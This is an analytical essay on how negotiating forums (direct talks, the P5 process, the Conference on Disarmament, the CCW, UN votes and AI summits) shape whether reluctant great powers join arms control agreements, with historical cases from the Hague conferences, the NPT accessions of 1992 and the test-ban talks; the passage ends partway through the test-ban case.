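# How the choice of negotiating forum affects whether reluctant great powers join arms control and AI agreements

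## What is a negotiating forum, and what counts as joining an agreement?

China has refused for years to join three-way nuclear arms talks with the United States and Russia, which have the largest arsenals. Yet it belongs to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the Chemical Weapons Convention and other arms control treaties that many states negotiated.

In arms control agreements, states limit, ban or disclose weapons and military activities. They negotiate each agreement in a forum, which can be anything from two delegations in a closed room to a UN hall with nearly every country present. A reluctant power is a great power that would rather have no agreement, or no talks, on the terms offered. Some diplomats and scholars think the choice of forum can decide whether such a power takes part at all. They argue that it can easily turn down a rival's invitation but would find it harder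 to be the only one of a hundred states to refuse. Others expect the reverse, because in a large forum its refusal is less conspicuous among other objectors, and it often has a veto. Governments now face this choice of forum for military AI and for the risks of the most advanced AI systems.

### Four features of a forum

Writers use "multilateral" in two incompatible ways. Defense One's *China is Willing to Negotiate on Nuclear Arms*, an essay from Donald Trump's first term, uses "multilateral" for an agreement among a few powerful states and "international" for a treaty negotiated at the UN. Most diplomats call the UN kind multilateral. It is clearer to distinguish direct talks between only two governments, small-group talks among about three to ten chosen states, and large forums open to most or all states.

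Besides size, forums differ in how they reach decisions, who controls the agenda and how much outsiders can see.

A forum's membership rules can filter out opponents. The rules of the Conference on Disarmament (2003), the standing arms control negotiating body in Geneva, give seats to the nuclear-weapon states and 60 others. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, gives a seat to every state that has joined it. The *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) let other states attend as observers. In 2008, Ireland hosted the Diplomatic Conference on Cluster Munitions to negotiate a treaty on bombs and shells that scatter smaller explosives. That conference's *Draft Rules of Procedure* (2008) were more restrictive. They limited full participation to states that had subscribed to the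 Wellington Declaration, a February 2008 pledge to conclude a ban, so a government had to accept the aim before it could vote on the text.

A forum's decision rule determines whether one unwilling state can block the others. Under a consensus rule, nothing passes if any participant objects, and silence counts as consent. The Conference on Disarmament's written rules require consensus. The CCW's conference rules only refer to an article of the convention, and consensus there rests on custom. In the CCW Third Review Conference's *Summary Record of the 1st Meeting* (2007), the president noted that the parties had always negotiated by consensus and had never taken a decision by vote. No one objected, and the practice continued.

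Other forums can adopt a text by vote. At Dublin, delegates had to seek general agreement first, but if that failed, the conference could decide matters of substance by two-thirds of those present and voting. The UN General Assembly has similar rules, according to a UN note for the World Conference on Disaster Risk Reduction: two-thirds on "important" matters and a simple majority on the rest. Neither body counts abstentions when calculating the majority. If 120 states attend and 45 abstain, a text can pass by 50 votes to 25, with the support of fewer than half the states in the room. A reluctant power that abstains to avoid offence therefore makes the text easier to pass than if it voted against.

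Control of the agenda gets less attention than the veto but may matter as much. The Conference on Disarmament must adopt its agenda and programme of work by consensus each year, so any member can stop a negotiation before it begins. Reaching Critical Will's *Conference on Disarmament*, a page by a disarmament campaign group, reports that no programme has moved forward since 1996. Supplying the first draft is another form of control. At Dublin, negotiations started from a complete draft convention written before the conference, and a state that wanted to weaken it needed a two-thirds majority for its amendment if the matter came to a vote. In the CCW, a group of government experts prepares the texts. The CCW (2025) mandate for the group on autonomous weapons required it to formulate its proposals and adopt its report by consensus, so a state that wants to strengthen a text needs every other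 state to agree.

The argument about standing alone depends on publicity. All three sets of rules open plenary meetings to the public by default. But the CCW and Dublin rules close most working groups, where much of the bargaining happens, and the Conference on Disarmament can meet informally. The Dublin rules let any delegate demand a roll-call vote, in which each state is named and answers yes, no or abstention. A body that decides by consensus produces no list of how each state voted. Its records may show who spoke against a proposal, but a state can also object in a closed meeting or let a like-minded state object for it.

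The decision rule can also affect how public a meeting is. Varella reported in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (2024) that the CCW's annual meeting in November 2024 ran in informal mode because Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only with restrictions on observers. She wrote for a campaign group with a stake in the dispute, but her account shows clearly enough that where procedure needs consensus, a state that objects to observers can bargain over who gets to watch.

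Seven forums recur in the arms control record and in AI diplomacy. Two of them, the P5 process and the AI summits, have little formal procedure. The P5 process brings together the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, known as the P5: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* describes it as a semi-regular dialogue with a rotating chair. The AI summits are a series of government meetings that began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023.

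| Forum | Who takes part | Decision rule | Can one state block? | Does the result bind? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct talks | Two governments | Both must agree | Yes | A treaty does, once both ratify it; a joint statement does not |
| P5 process | The five permanent Security Council members | No formal vote; in practice all five must agree | Yes | No; it has produced joint statements and a glossary |
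| Conference on Disarmament | 65 member states | Consensus, including on the agenda | Yes | A treaty drafted there binds the states that ratify it |
| CCW | 128 states parties; others observe | Consensus, by custom | Yes | A protocol binds the states that accept it |
| UN General Assembly | All UN members | Simple majority, or two-thirds on important matters | No | No; disarmament resolutions are recommendations |
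| Stand-alone treaty conference | States that accept the host's terms | Set by the conference; at Dublin, two-thirds if general agreement failed | Not where the rules allow a vote | The treaty binds the states that ratify it |
| AI summit | Governments that the host invites, often alongside companies | No vote; each government decides whether to endorse | It can withhold its own name but cannot stop others from endorsing | No |

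The same subject can have quite different outcomes in two of the forums in these rows. In October 2026 a General Assembly committee approved a resolution, backed by 163 states, that called for negotiations on autonomous weapons. A month later the CCW parties failed to agree on a mandate for a binding treaty and instead agreed to work for two years on an instrument whose legal status is undecided, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The United States, Russia and Israel had opposed the binding treaty mandate, and Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* notes that any one of the CCW's 128 parties can prevent agreement by objecting.

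Voting forums can adopt a treaty over a great power's objection, but the treaty binds only the states that consent to it, so the great power can still stay out. The UN Security Council can impose obligations on states, but each of its five permanent members has a veto there. A forum can change how refusal looks and whether the other states go ahead without the refuser.

### Five stages of joining

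"China joined" or "the United States took part" can describe very different commitments. It helps to separate five stages:

1. Attending: a government sends a delegation, perhaps only as an observer.
2. Negotiating: its delegates propose, trade and amend text.
3. Signing or endorsing: it signs a treaty, or puts its name to a political declaration.
4. Ratifying: it completes its domestic procedures and formally accepts the treaty as binding. A state that never signed can accede instead, which has the same legal effect.
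5. Complying: it does what the agreement requires.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions, shows that completing one stage of joining a treaty does not guarantee the next. According to Defense One, it was the first international nuclear treaty China helped write. China and the United States both signed it, China in 1996, but thirty years later neither has ratified it. Russia ratified it, then revoked its ratification in 2023 to "mirror" the American position, as USAfrica's *China rejects U.S. push to join nuclear talks with Russia* (2025) recounts. The treaty has not entered into force because every state on a fixed list must ratify it first, and several of those ratifications are still missing.

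Compliance with the test ban is also in dispute. In October 2025, President Trump ordered US nuclear testing to resume, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Winter 2026 Bulletin* (2026). In a speech to the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026, a senior US official accused China of secret tests, according to Dawn's *US urges new ‘three-way nuclear deal’ with Russia and China* (2026), though this was an accusation rather than a finding. Yet a count of great-power signatures in 1996 would have made the test ban look like a great success.

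Agreements between only two states can also fail to take effect after they are signed. In 1993, the United States and Russia signed START II, which would have cut their deployed nuclear warheads, but it never took effect, and Russia withdrew from it in 2002 (Outlook India, *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together*, 2026). New START, which the same two states signed in 2010, did take effect. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed up to 18 on-site inspections a year, though the inspections stopped well before the treaty expired in February 2026.

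Political declarations do not require ratification, and some contain few specific commitments. At a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, the Chinese, Russian and American leaders agreed to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". They set no date, and Vladimir Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

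States can also reach the last stage without passing through the earlier ones. China has rejected calls for new agreements requiring it to announce missile launches in advance. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* points out that China still voluntarily gave notice of two ballistic missile tests into the Pacific Ocean, in 2024 and 2026. Attendance is easy to reverse. China observed an international partnership on verifying nuclear disarmament from 2014 to 2017, then stopped attending.

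A state that completes all five stages may still have given up very little. How much it gives up depends on the agreement's depth, meaning how far the agreement makes a state change what it would otherwise do.

### Three kinds of reluctance

A government may be reluctant to accept any limit at all, to accept the proposed terms, or to negotiate in the proposed format. Changing the forum directly addresses only reluctance about the format.

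China is likely to resist any limit on hypersonic weapons, very fast missiles that can manoeuvre in flight. The arms control researchers Meier and Staack (2022), in *Engaging China on Multilateral Arms Control*, judged that China led the United States in these weapons and was therefore unlikely to discuss even transparency, let alone caps. A larger forum does not obviously help. At the NPT's review conference in August 2022, which most of the world's states were entitled to attend, China successfully resisted calls for a moratorium on producing fissile material, the plutonium and enriched uranium that go into warheads. On the second-to-last day of the same conference, it did drop its objection to wording on transparency and reporting, but the compromise wording would have committed it to much less than a moratorium, which would have constrained its build-up.

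When Chinese officials turn down talks with Washington and Moscow, they mostly profess reluctance about terms, and the reason they give is the difference in warhead numbers. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's 2024 estimates, cited by USAfrica, gave the United States 3,708 warheads, Russia 4,380 and China 500. If terms are the real obstacle, different terms should move China even in a small group. The European Council on Foreign Relations suggests a voluntary three-way ceiling of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, which China might tolerate because it is unlikely to exceed that number. For the same reason, the ceiling would be shallow, at least for China.

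Defense One argues that Chinese leaders regard nuclear agreements among a few powerful states as domination, and treaties negotiated at the UN as fairer and more stable. But Meier and Staack point out that China took part in the small-group negotiations on the Iranian and North Korean nuclear programmes, and they think it valued them partly because it had equal standing with the other major powers. They also say China dislikes humanitarian weapons treaties that states concluded by bypassing consensus. It has stayed out of the bans on landmines and cluster munitions, though it attends their meetings as an observer. Equal standing and a veto therefore seem to matter to China, which probably doesn't object to small groups as such.

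Outsiders can't easily tell whether a government objects to the format of negotiations or to any limits at all, and governments have reason to blur the two because objecting to the format is more respectable. Britain and France have been reluctant to discuss their arsenals outside the P5 process. The European Council on Foreign Relations attributes this mainly to the smaller size of those arsenals, though it looks like a preference about format. A government's stated willingness to negotiate can also mislead. Defense One took China to be ready to negotiate at the UN on a ban on producing fissile material. But Pakistan has blocked the start of those negotiations in the Conference on Disarmament for decades, so China has not had to show whether its offer was sincere. Meier and Staack report that many observers wonder whether Beijing encourages Pakistan to block them.

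China's record of refusing small nuclear talks and joining large treaties is therefore weaker evidence about the effect of forums than it first appears. China acceded to the NPT in 1992, more than two decades after the treaty entered into force, so pressure during the original negotiations cannot explain its decision. The treaty recognises China as a nuclear-weapon state and does not cap its warheads, whereas the three-way talks proposed by Washington are meant to produce a cap. Because both the format and the terms differed, isolating the effect of the forum requires cases in which countries were asked to accept roughly the same terms in different settings.

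## Why might a state that refuses direct talks join a larger forum?

A state might reject a draft treaty in direct talks with a rival but accept the same draft in a forum where 150 states already support it. If its arsenal and interests are the same in both cases, something about the forum must explain the difference. Refusing there may damage its standing more, or a seat may carry a status it wants. Accepting may look less like giving in to the rival. Or the other states may be ready to write the rules without it.

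### What could draw a reluctant power in

A state isolated by refusing what most others accept can lose standing, support or later bargaining power. *Deflective Cooperation* (Mantilla, 2023) finds concern about such losses in British government files on the talks that led to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In 1971 Britain proposed a UN General Assembly text on the laws of war that deliberately left out weapons, then withdrew it when a rival text that covered them won overwhelming support. British delegates admitted privately that they had to avoid isolation because it would embarrass them and make other delegations less likely to trust their good faith in later debates.

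Refusing direct talks with a rival does very little harm to a government's reputation. The government expects the rival to complain, and third states may never learn what the rival offered.

How much isolation hurts a government depends on whose opinion it values. Complaints from 150 distant governments may matter less to a great power than complaints from five allies. *The Social Context of International Institutions* (Davis, 2024) similarly treats states' existing relations as the foundation for cooperation within institutions. Mantilla thinks great powers are most vulnerable when they compete with one another for leadership. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both courted newly independent states, so either would have helped its rival by openly defying them. Public opinion at home can add to the pressure.

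A great power can also reduce the disapproval while giving up little and without joining. Meier and Staack think China sees the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions as a way to build bridges with the global South. China endorses the principle that states which use cluster munitions are responsible for clearing them, but it keeps its own cluster munitions.

A state may join a larger forum to gain equal status, even if no one would disapprove of its staying out. In *Ascending Order* (2022), Rohan Mukherjee argues that rising powers want recognition as the equals of established ones, and that this shapes whether they accept an international order. One of his cases is Japan and the naval treaties between the world wars. He also thinks a rising power may pursue status by leaving an institution or breaking its rules. A reviewer objected that Mukherjee doesn't persuasively explain why other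 states would respond with recognition instead of stigma or isolation. The reviewer also thought the theory neglected domestic politics, most strikingly in the Japanese case.

If a government mainly wants equal status, a small forum may suit it better than the UN. In the General Assembly, China has one vote, the same as Malta. In the P5 process, it has the same standing as the United States despite its much smaller arsenal. Meier and Staack report that Chinese officials often and proudly cite the P5's January 2022 statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought".

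Accepting a rival's invitation can also look like yielding, particularly when the rival issues it in public. On 5 March 2020, President Trump tweeted that he would propose a three-way arms control initiative with China and Russia, and China rejected the idea the next day. Defense One pointed out that Trump had already used China as a scapegoat when he withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, a US-Russian agreement that did not include China, so Chinese leaders had reason to suspect another pretext.

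A draft from Mexico or Sweden would not carry that history. Meier and Staack suggest presenting nuclear risk reduction as a "global good", which may persuade China more than presenting arms control as a restraint on military competition. But this mostly seems to be an argument for a neutral sponsor rather than a larger forum. A mediator could sponsor talks among three delegations as easily as among 150, and a UN text that everyone knows the United States wrote has no neutral sponsor.

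Finally, a government may join because the others will go ahead anyway. In *Ruling the World* (2000), Gruber used European monetary union and the North American Free Trade Agreement to argue that some members of voluntary agreements end up worse off than before the agreement existed, but join because staying outside would be worse still. States that would benefit with or without these reluctant members have what Gruber called "go-it-alone power".

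Suppose a government values the original situation at 0, an agreement that includes it at −4, and the same agreement without it at −7. Once the others are going ahead, it will join because −4 is better than −7, though it would have preferred no agreement at all. Rosecrance, in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis*, credited Gruber with new insight into why states join institutions against balance-of-power considerations, but disputed his explanation of why institutions are becoming stronger and more numerous.

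The argument about go-it-alone power fits trade better than arms control. A country outside a trade bloc may lose customers, but a country outside a weapons ban keeps its weapons while others give up theirs, and may well be militarily better off. For go-it-alone power to work in arms control, outsiders have to lose something. The Chemical Weapons Convention creates some loss by restricting its members' trade in certain chemicals with non-members. States that write technical rules early can also put latecomers at a disadvantage, because latecomers have to accept wording that suits someone else.

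### Johnston's theory of social influence

Socialisation, the process by which members of a group come to behave as the group expects, may explain why a great power would care about disapproval that brings no sanctions. In *Treating International Institutions as Social Environments*, the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston (2001) complained that other scholars had neglected this process. Those who think of institutions as contracts had ignored it partly because changes in a state's interests are hard to observe.

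Johnston's *Social States* (2008) applies the idea to China's conduct in security institutions between 1980 and 2000. It distinguishes three processes. In mimicking, a newcomer copies the other members. In persuasion, officials change their minds about what their country should want. In social influence, the government's goals stay the same, but it acts differently to win the group's praise and avoid its disapproval.

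In Johnston's theory, states value this kind of praise and avoid shame for their own sake, even if no aid or trade follows. Ordinary concern for reputation is more practical, since a state keeps its word so that others will deal with it later. The British delegates of 1971 worried about both shame and reputation. Their embarrassment fits Johnston's theory, while their concern about seeming to act in good faith is a calculation any bargainer would make.

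Persuasion and social influence should lead to different behavior. Officials whom the group has persuaded will probably defend the agreement in private and comply even when nobody is watching. A government that responds only to social influence will probably keep complaining in private and look for loopholes, and it may gradually abandon the agreement once others lose interest.

Scholars of collective action have often favoured small groups, in which members can monitor one another and each contribution makes a noticeable difference. Johnston argued that socialisation raises questions about this preference. If approval is the reward, a larger audience can supply more of it, provided that it can see what each state does. Persuasion probably works better among a few officials who meet repeatedly in private. His theory therefore supports a large forum much more clearly for changing a government's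 behaviour than for changing its views.

Johnston's cases include the Conference on Disarmament, the test ban, the CCW and a regional security dialogue in Southeast Asia, but his evidence has limits. Olson (2012), in *Challenging the Predominant Modes of Thought*, a review of Johnston's book, notes that the book draws largely on anonymous interviews with Chinese, American and Canadian officials between 1996 and 2001. Chinese thinking may have changed since then, and the secrecy around Chinese security policy made the research difficult even at the time. Olson also notes that Johnston raises cases that may count against his own theory, including China's refusal to sign the Ottawa Treaty, the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines.

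### How a large forum can protect a refuser

China shared the blame for refusing the landmine ban with the United States and Russia, which also stayed out. Blame was shared even more clearly over the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which all five NPT nuclear-weapon states opposed. Meier and Staack report that no country with nuclear weapons even sent observers to the treaty members' conference in June 2022. The treaty's supporters can therefore criticise the nuclear powers as a group but can't isolate any one of them.

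Rivals may even cooperate to avoid isolation. Mantilla found that the superpowers competed for the favour of non-aligned states, but worked together once those states sought limits on weapons that both superpowers wanted to keep. This is a serious problem for the isolation argument, which relies on competition between great powers to make refusal politically damaging. That competition may ease just when the proposed limits begin to hurt them both.

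Under a consensus rule, a reluctant power can hide its opposition completely if another state objects first, because it can then keep quiet about a text it dislikes or even praise it. China is suspected of hiding behind Pakistan's objections in this way in Geneva. At the 2022 NPT review conference, Russia still blocked a final document after China dropped its objection on transparency, and Beijing called the failure "regrettable". Meier and Staack recount that the conference president had the impression that the two had no overall strategic coordination, so China may well have been sincere. But a state gives up nothing by making a concession if another state is going to block the text anyway.

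If nobody else objects, the reluctant power can use the consensus rule to block an agreement on its own. It then takes the blame, though it can present its objection as a concern about drafting or procedure. Its objection prevents an agreement among all the forum's members, whereas refusing direct talks would prevent only an agreement with its rival. Gruber's mechanism then stops working, because the others cannot go ahead in that forum without the objector. They have to start again elsewhere, perhaps after losing several years.

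A reluctant power may do better by helping to write a weak text than by blocking a strong one. Mantilla calls this deflective cooperation: governments that do not want an agreement take part as if they did, and steer the negotiation towards something that sounds good and costs them little. He describes several methods from the CCW negotiations:

- Sceptical governments tried to move the subject to another forum, where they could smother it. These attempts mostly failed.
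- They separated weapons from the wider revision of humanitarian law, so that each could proceed under different rules and at a different pace.
- They tried to turn negotiations into discussions that could not take decisions.
- They used meetings of government experts in out-of-the-way Swiss cities, which poorer states were less likely to attend.
- They insisted on consensus as the only realistic way to make arms control, which deprived the majority of its votes.
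- They cited their own national experts to argue that the science on how much harm the weapons caused was inconclusive.

The resulting treaty was closer to what the superpowers wanted than to the bans other states had asked for. Mantilla's *Social Pressure and the Making of Wartime Civilian Protection Rules* describes a related tactic in the 1970s, "leadership capture", in which governments respond to pressure by taking over leadership of the effort. This lets them save face and gain influence over the wording.

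Mantilla sees some substance in the resulting treaties. The superpowers spent more than ten years trying to make the CCW acceptable, which they probably would not have done if they had thought it harmless. A weak treaty can also give campaigners something to attack and improve, and frustration with the CCW eventually led to the landmine ban. But a state that joins only after weakening the text has still not accepted the terms it refused.

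An agreement can be diluted without any clever tactics, because it is hard to combine a large membership with demanding terms. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little beyond what they would have done anyway. Agreements that require larger changes, they argued, need stronger enforcement because they give members more reason to cheat.

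If all members must accept the same terms, each additional reluctant member pushes the terms closer to the little it will accept. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) argues that states can reduce this trade-off between broad membership and deep cooperation by starting with the governments that want the most cooperation and admitting less eager ones later. That approach suits a trade bloc or a group that shares safety research. It is much harder to use when the reluctant power is one of the main rivals in an arms race, since the others may refuse to limit themselves until it does.

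Larger groups can be more likely to fail even when their members want similar things. Detemple and Kosfeld (2025) ran laboratory experiments in which groups could set up an institution to penalise members who did not contribute to a common good. Failure was about 45% more likely as group size increased, although individual preferences were similar. They attribute this partly to the voting rule and partly to holdouts, who were more reluctant to change their minds in larger groups. Under the isolation argument, holdouts should give way more readily as the majority grows. Laboratory participants have no allies or international standing to lose, so this is weak evidence about diplomacy, but it counts against the assumption that a bigger group always exerts more pressure.

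### An illustration with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows how these mechanisms interact. The numbers are invented, and only their relative size matters. Assume that a state joins an agreement if its isolation cost is greater than its net loss from joining, which is 10. Each supporter of the agreement adds 0.1 to the isolation cost, and states that refuse together share the blame equally. The isolation cost is then

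$$C = \frac{n \times 0.1 \times v}{r}$$

where $n$ is the number of supporters, $v$ is the fraction of the blame that remains visible, and $r$ is the number of states refusing.

| Situation | Isolation cost | Net loss from joining | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 150 supporters, one refuser, fully visible | 15 | 10 | Joins |
| Another state's veto hides four fifths of the blame | 3 | 10 | Stays out |
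| Three refusers share the blame equally | 5 | 10 | Stays out |
| The veto still hides four fifths, but negotiators weaken the text | 3 | 2 | Joins |
| Fully visible, but the agreement threatens a vital interest | 15 | 100 | Stays out |

In direct talks, the rival is the only supporter, so the isolation penalty for refusing is 0.1. Moving to the large forum therefore changes the decision only if the net loss is between 0.1 and 15. A state facing a smaller loss would have accepted its rival's offer, and no realistic majority is big enough to outweigh a larger one. Even if all 192 other UN members supported the agreement, the isolation penalty would reach only 19.2, far short of 100.

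A list of signatories would not show whether the state gave up 10 to join, or gave up 2 because negotiators had removed most of what it objected to.

When refusing states share the blame, one state's decision to join can also lead the others to join. Suppose three states refuse, and they would lose 4, 7 and 10 by joining. Isolation causes each a loss of 5, so the first joins. The remaining two now lose about 7.5 each from isolation, which is enough to move the second. The last then faces a loss of about 15 and joins as well. This is the most hopeful case for the isolation argument, because nobody had to persuade the most reluctant state directly. But a great power that will never join can keep another out indefinitely. If a power that would lose 100 by joining replaces one of the easier states, it will always refuse, so the state that would lose 10 never bears more than about half the blame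 and stays out too.

Real governments give some supporters more weight than others, and nobody can measure the harm of isolation on the same scale as the loss of a missile programme. The calculation also leaves out status, the fear of yielding and other states' ability to proceed without the reluctant one. All three could be included by adjusting the net loss, which would be smaller if the state were offered a prestigious seat, if a neutral party sponsored the talks, or if other states credibly threatened to go ahead without it.

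### Four tests of a real forum effect

A great power's signature on a large treaty does not show that the forum affected its decision. Better evidence would start with how the same state responded to the same issue in different forums, ideally on nearly identical terms. China's refusal of three-way talks and its membership of the NPT are a poor comparison because the terms differed as well as the forum. A much better case would be a government that rejected a particular limit in direct talks and accepted it at a conference a few years later.

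The second test is whether the government changed its position after the forum changed or the majority grew, and before any other event that could explain the shift equally well, such as a new leader taking office or the military finishing its tests of the weapon in question. Defense One attributes the change in China's view of arms control treaties to its growing familiarity with the UN after it took its seat in 1971. That may be right, but China didn't join the NPT until 1992, after its economic opening had begun. Too much else changed over those two decades for the timing to be strong evidence of the UN's influence.

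The third test is whether officials said privately that isolation mattered. Public statements are unreliable because a government that gives in to pressure would usually rather claim it acted on principle. Mantilla could use the archives of four governments and the International Committee of the Red Cross, but those records concerned events about half a century old. For recent talks, including those on AI, researchers mostly have interviews and leaks. Even internal memos can mislead, since a diplomat who wants to sign may exaggerate the danger of isolation to win an argument with the defence ministry.

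The fourth test is that the text the state accepts should be no weaker than the one it refused. *Forum Isolation* (Mantilla, 2018) describes a case that does well on the test of private evidence but badly on this one. In 1949, Britain and France moved from staunch opposition to support for a rule on civil wars in the Geneva Conventions. The paper uses archives from several countries to argue that isolation at the negotiations pushed them into it. Behind the scenes, they also inserted deliberately ambiguous language to protect their security interests, which later made it easier for governments to avoid applying the rule in many conflicts.

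## Has fear of standing alone ever changed a great power's decision?

The most promising cases for the isolation argument are Germany in 1899, China and France in 1992, and China again in 1996, but none passes all four tests. China's signature of the test ban in 1996 comes closest. Chinese officials argued in private about their country's standing, and the treaty they accepted banned explosions that China had wanted it to allow.

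### Germany at the Hague conferences

Tsar Nicholas II of Russia proposed the first Hague Peace Conference to discuss limits on armaments, and later added the peaceful settlement of disputes to the agenda. Representatives of 26 governments met on 18 May 1899. American Foreign Relations' *Arbitration Mediation and Conciliation* says Washington had no interest in limiting armaments, but told its delegates to propose a permanent tribunal modelled on the US Supreme Court. Sir Julian Pauncefote, the chief British delegate, suggested a looser permanent court, which two governments could use if both agreed to arbitrate.

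Germany objected to a permanent tribunal. In mid-June a German delegate, Philipp Zorn, told the arbitration committee that Kaiser Wilhelm II considered it derogatory to his divine prerogative, according to *The Peace Conference*, a cable printed in New Zealand's Manawatu Herald. A few days later, the Auckland Star's *International Arbitration*, headlined "The Kaiser alone stands out", reported that the other powers had accepted the tribunal and that two German delegates had gone to Berlin to win him over. One of the two was in fact an American, who carried a letter from Andrew White, the head of the US delegation, to the German foreign minister, Bernhard von Bülow. White argued mainly that the world would blame Germany if the court failed.

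The Kaiser gave way within weeks of refusing. That timing is better evidence for the isolation argument than anything in the later cases, because so little else changed in Germany in those weeks.

In the margin of a report from Bülow, the Kaiser wrote privately that he had agreed to this nonsense only so that the Tsar would not lose face before Europe, and that in practice he would go on relying on God and his sharp sword. He apparently cared more about the goodwill of one fellow monarch than about the disapproval of the whole conference. His opinion of arbitration had not changed.

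In return, Germany also got the conference to drop Russia's proposal to make arbitration compulsory for a few minor kinds of dispute. The new Permanent Court of Arbitration was really an office in The Hague with a list of arbitrators. Each government could name up to four, and two states in dispute could pick from the list if both wanted to. Nobody could take Germany before the court without its consent, so the case does badly on the fourth test.

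Outsiders also could not easily tell who was responsible for the deletion. By early July, reports in Germany blamed Britain for the opposition to compulsory arbitration. According to Hansard, the British parliamentary record, a member of Parliament asked about these reports, and the government refused to describe its delegates' conduct because the conference had agreed to keep its proceedings confidential.

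Germany held out at the second conference, in 1907. About three quarters of the 44 states supported a general treaty that would make arbitration compulsory for certain disputes, but Germany voted against it, together with Austria-Hungary, Turkey and half a dozen smaller states. The supporters did not want to conclude the treaty over that much opposition, so the conference settled for a declaration endorsing the principle of compulsory arbitration.

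Yet Germany had already accepted some compulsory arbitration in direct talks with Britain. Their 1904 treaty obliged both to arbitrate certain legal disputes, with exceptions for vital interests and honour. Germany's chief delegate in 1907 argued that a state could make such promises to partners it had chosen, but not to the whole world. Germany had thus accepted an obligation in a treaty with one rival and refused a similar one in a large forum, which is the reverse of what the isolation argument predicts.

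The United States was more isolated than Germany, which had some support in 1907. In 1899 the United States opposed a ban on shells that spread asphyxiating gas. By the second conference it was the only power still opposed, and it did not give way.

### China and France join the Non-Proliferation Treaty

France and China both stayed out of the NPT until 1992. In June 1991 France announced that it would join, which left China as the only one of the five recognised nuclear powers that had neither joined nor said it would. In August 1991 China said that it would join too. China acceded in March 1992 and France in August 1992.

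The order of events suggests that isolation mattered, since China announced it would join about two months after it became the only great power outside the treaty. But Chinese leaders had other reasons to join in 1991. *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* (Gill and Medeiros, 2000) places the decision in a wider diplomatic campaign to repair China's image after the Tiananmen killings of 1989. China announced the decision during a visit by Japan's prime minister, the first leader of a major industrial democracy to come since the killings. The Gulf War earlier that year had also exposed Iraq's secret nuclear programme, which gave every nuclear power a new reason to value the treaty.

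Neither country had to give up any warheads. France had said in 1968 that it would behave as if it were a member, so joining changed its conduct little. China had to accept rules on nuclear exports, which affected its industry, but according to Gill and Medeiros, it first agreed to verifiable multilateral limits on its own weapons in the 1996 test ban. The NPT accessions therefore show, at most, that isolation can persuade a great power to accept a modest obligation.

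### China's demands in the test ban talks

A test ban was a much bigger sacrifice for China. Nuclear powers use test explosions to find out whether new warhead designs work, and China had carried out only 45, compared with 1,032 by the United States, according to *US can untie the nuclear knot* (Sha, 2014). Sha Zukang, China's chief negotiator from 1995, regarded the American campaign for a ban as an attempt to preserve an overwhelming lead.

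China nonetheless committed itself early. On 5 October 1993, the day it conducted a nuclear test, it promised to work for a test-ban treaty "no later than 1996". *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, written for Stanford's CISAC by Zou Yunhua, an army officer on the Chinese delegation, cites this as a promise China kept.

The talks ran from January 1994 to August 1996 in the Conference on Disarmament, which grew from 38 members to 61 during that time. Zou notes that the five nuclear powers also consulted each other every week. So China was negotiating in a large forum and a small group at once, and nobody can cleanly separate the effects of the two.

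After a year the delegates had a draft with more than a thousand pairs of brackets around disputed wording. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, observed that each nuclear power was trying to protect its arsenal. Britain and France wanted to be able to test the safety of their warheads in exceptional circumstances. China wanted to allow peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers had proposed for jobs such as digging canals. Other delegations saw this exception as a large loophole because a country could also learn about weapons from these explosions.

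China also objected to "national technical means", the satellites, sensors and other equipment that a state uses to monitor its rivals. The United States had far more of this equipment than China. Chinese negotiators feared that Washington would use information gathered this way to demand inspections of sensitive military sites. They wanted any inspection to require the support of two thirds of the treaty's executive council.

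The other exceptions disappeared in 1995. According to *Unfinished Business*, a history from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, Britain and France withdrew the safety-test proposal that year, and France and the United States committed to "zero yield", a ban on even the smallest nuclear explosions. China was then the only nuclear power still asking for an exception.

China made most of its concessions on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in the summer of 1996. Early in June it announced that it would stop nuclear testing after one more explosion. According to Gill and Medeiros, it abandoned its main objections shortly afterwards.

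| Issue | What China wanted | What the treaty says |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Peaceful nuclear explosions | Permission to conduct them | Banned; a later review conference could allow them, but only by consensus |
| National technical means | No role in verification | States may use them to support a request for an inspection, if they gathered the information lawfully |
| Approval of inspections | Two thirds of the executive council | 30 of the council's 51 members |
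| Entry into force | Ratification by every state able to test | Ratification by 44 named states, including all those able to test |

China lost on the first two issues, got a compromise on the third and largely won the fourth. China and the United States reached the compromise on inspections in direct talks late in the negotiation, when the chairman's text required only a simple majority of the council.

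This case is much stronger than Germany's on the fourth test. The final ban was stricter than what China first proposed, and China obeyed the ban's central rule by ending its nuclear tests.

### Pressure on China

Russia, the United States and Britain had all stopped testing by the end of 1992, and France had suspended its tests, but China continued. In May 1995 the members of the NPT agreed to extend it indefinitely, partly because the nuclear powers had promised to conclude a test ban, and China carried out another test within days.

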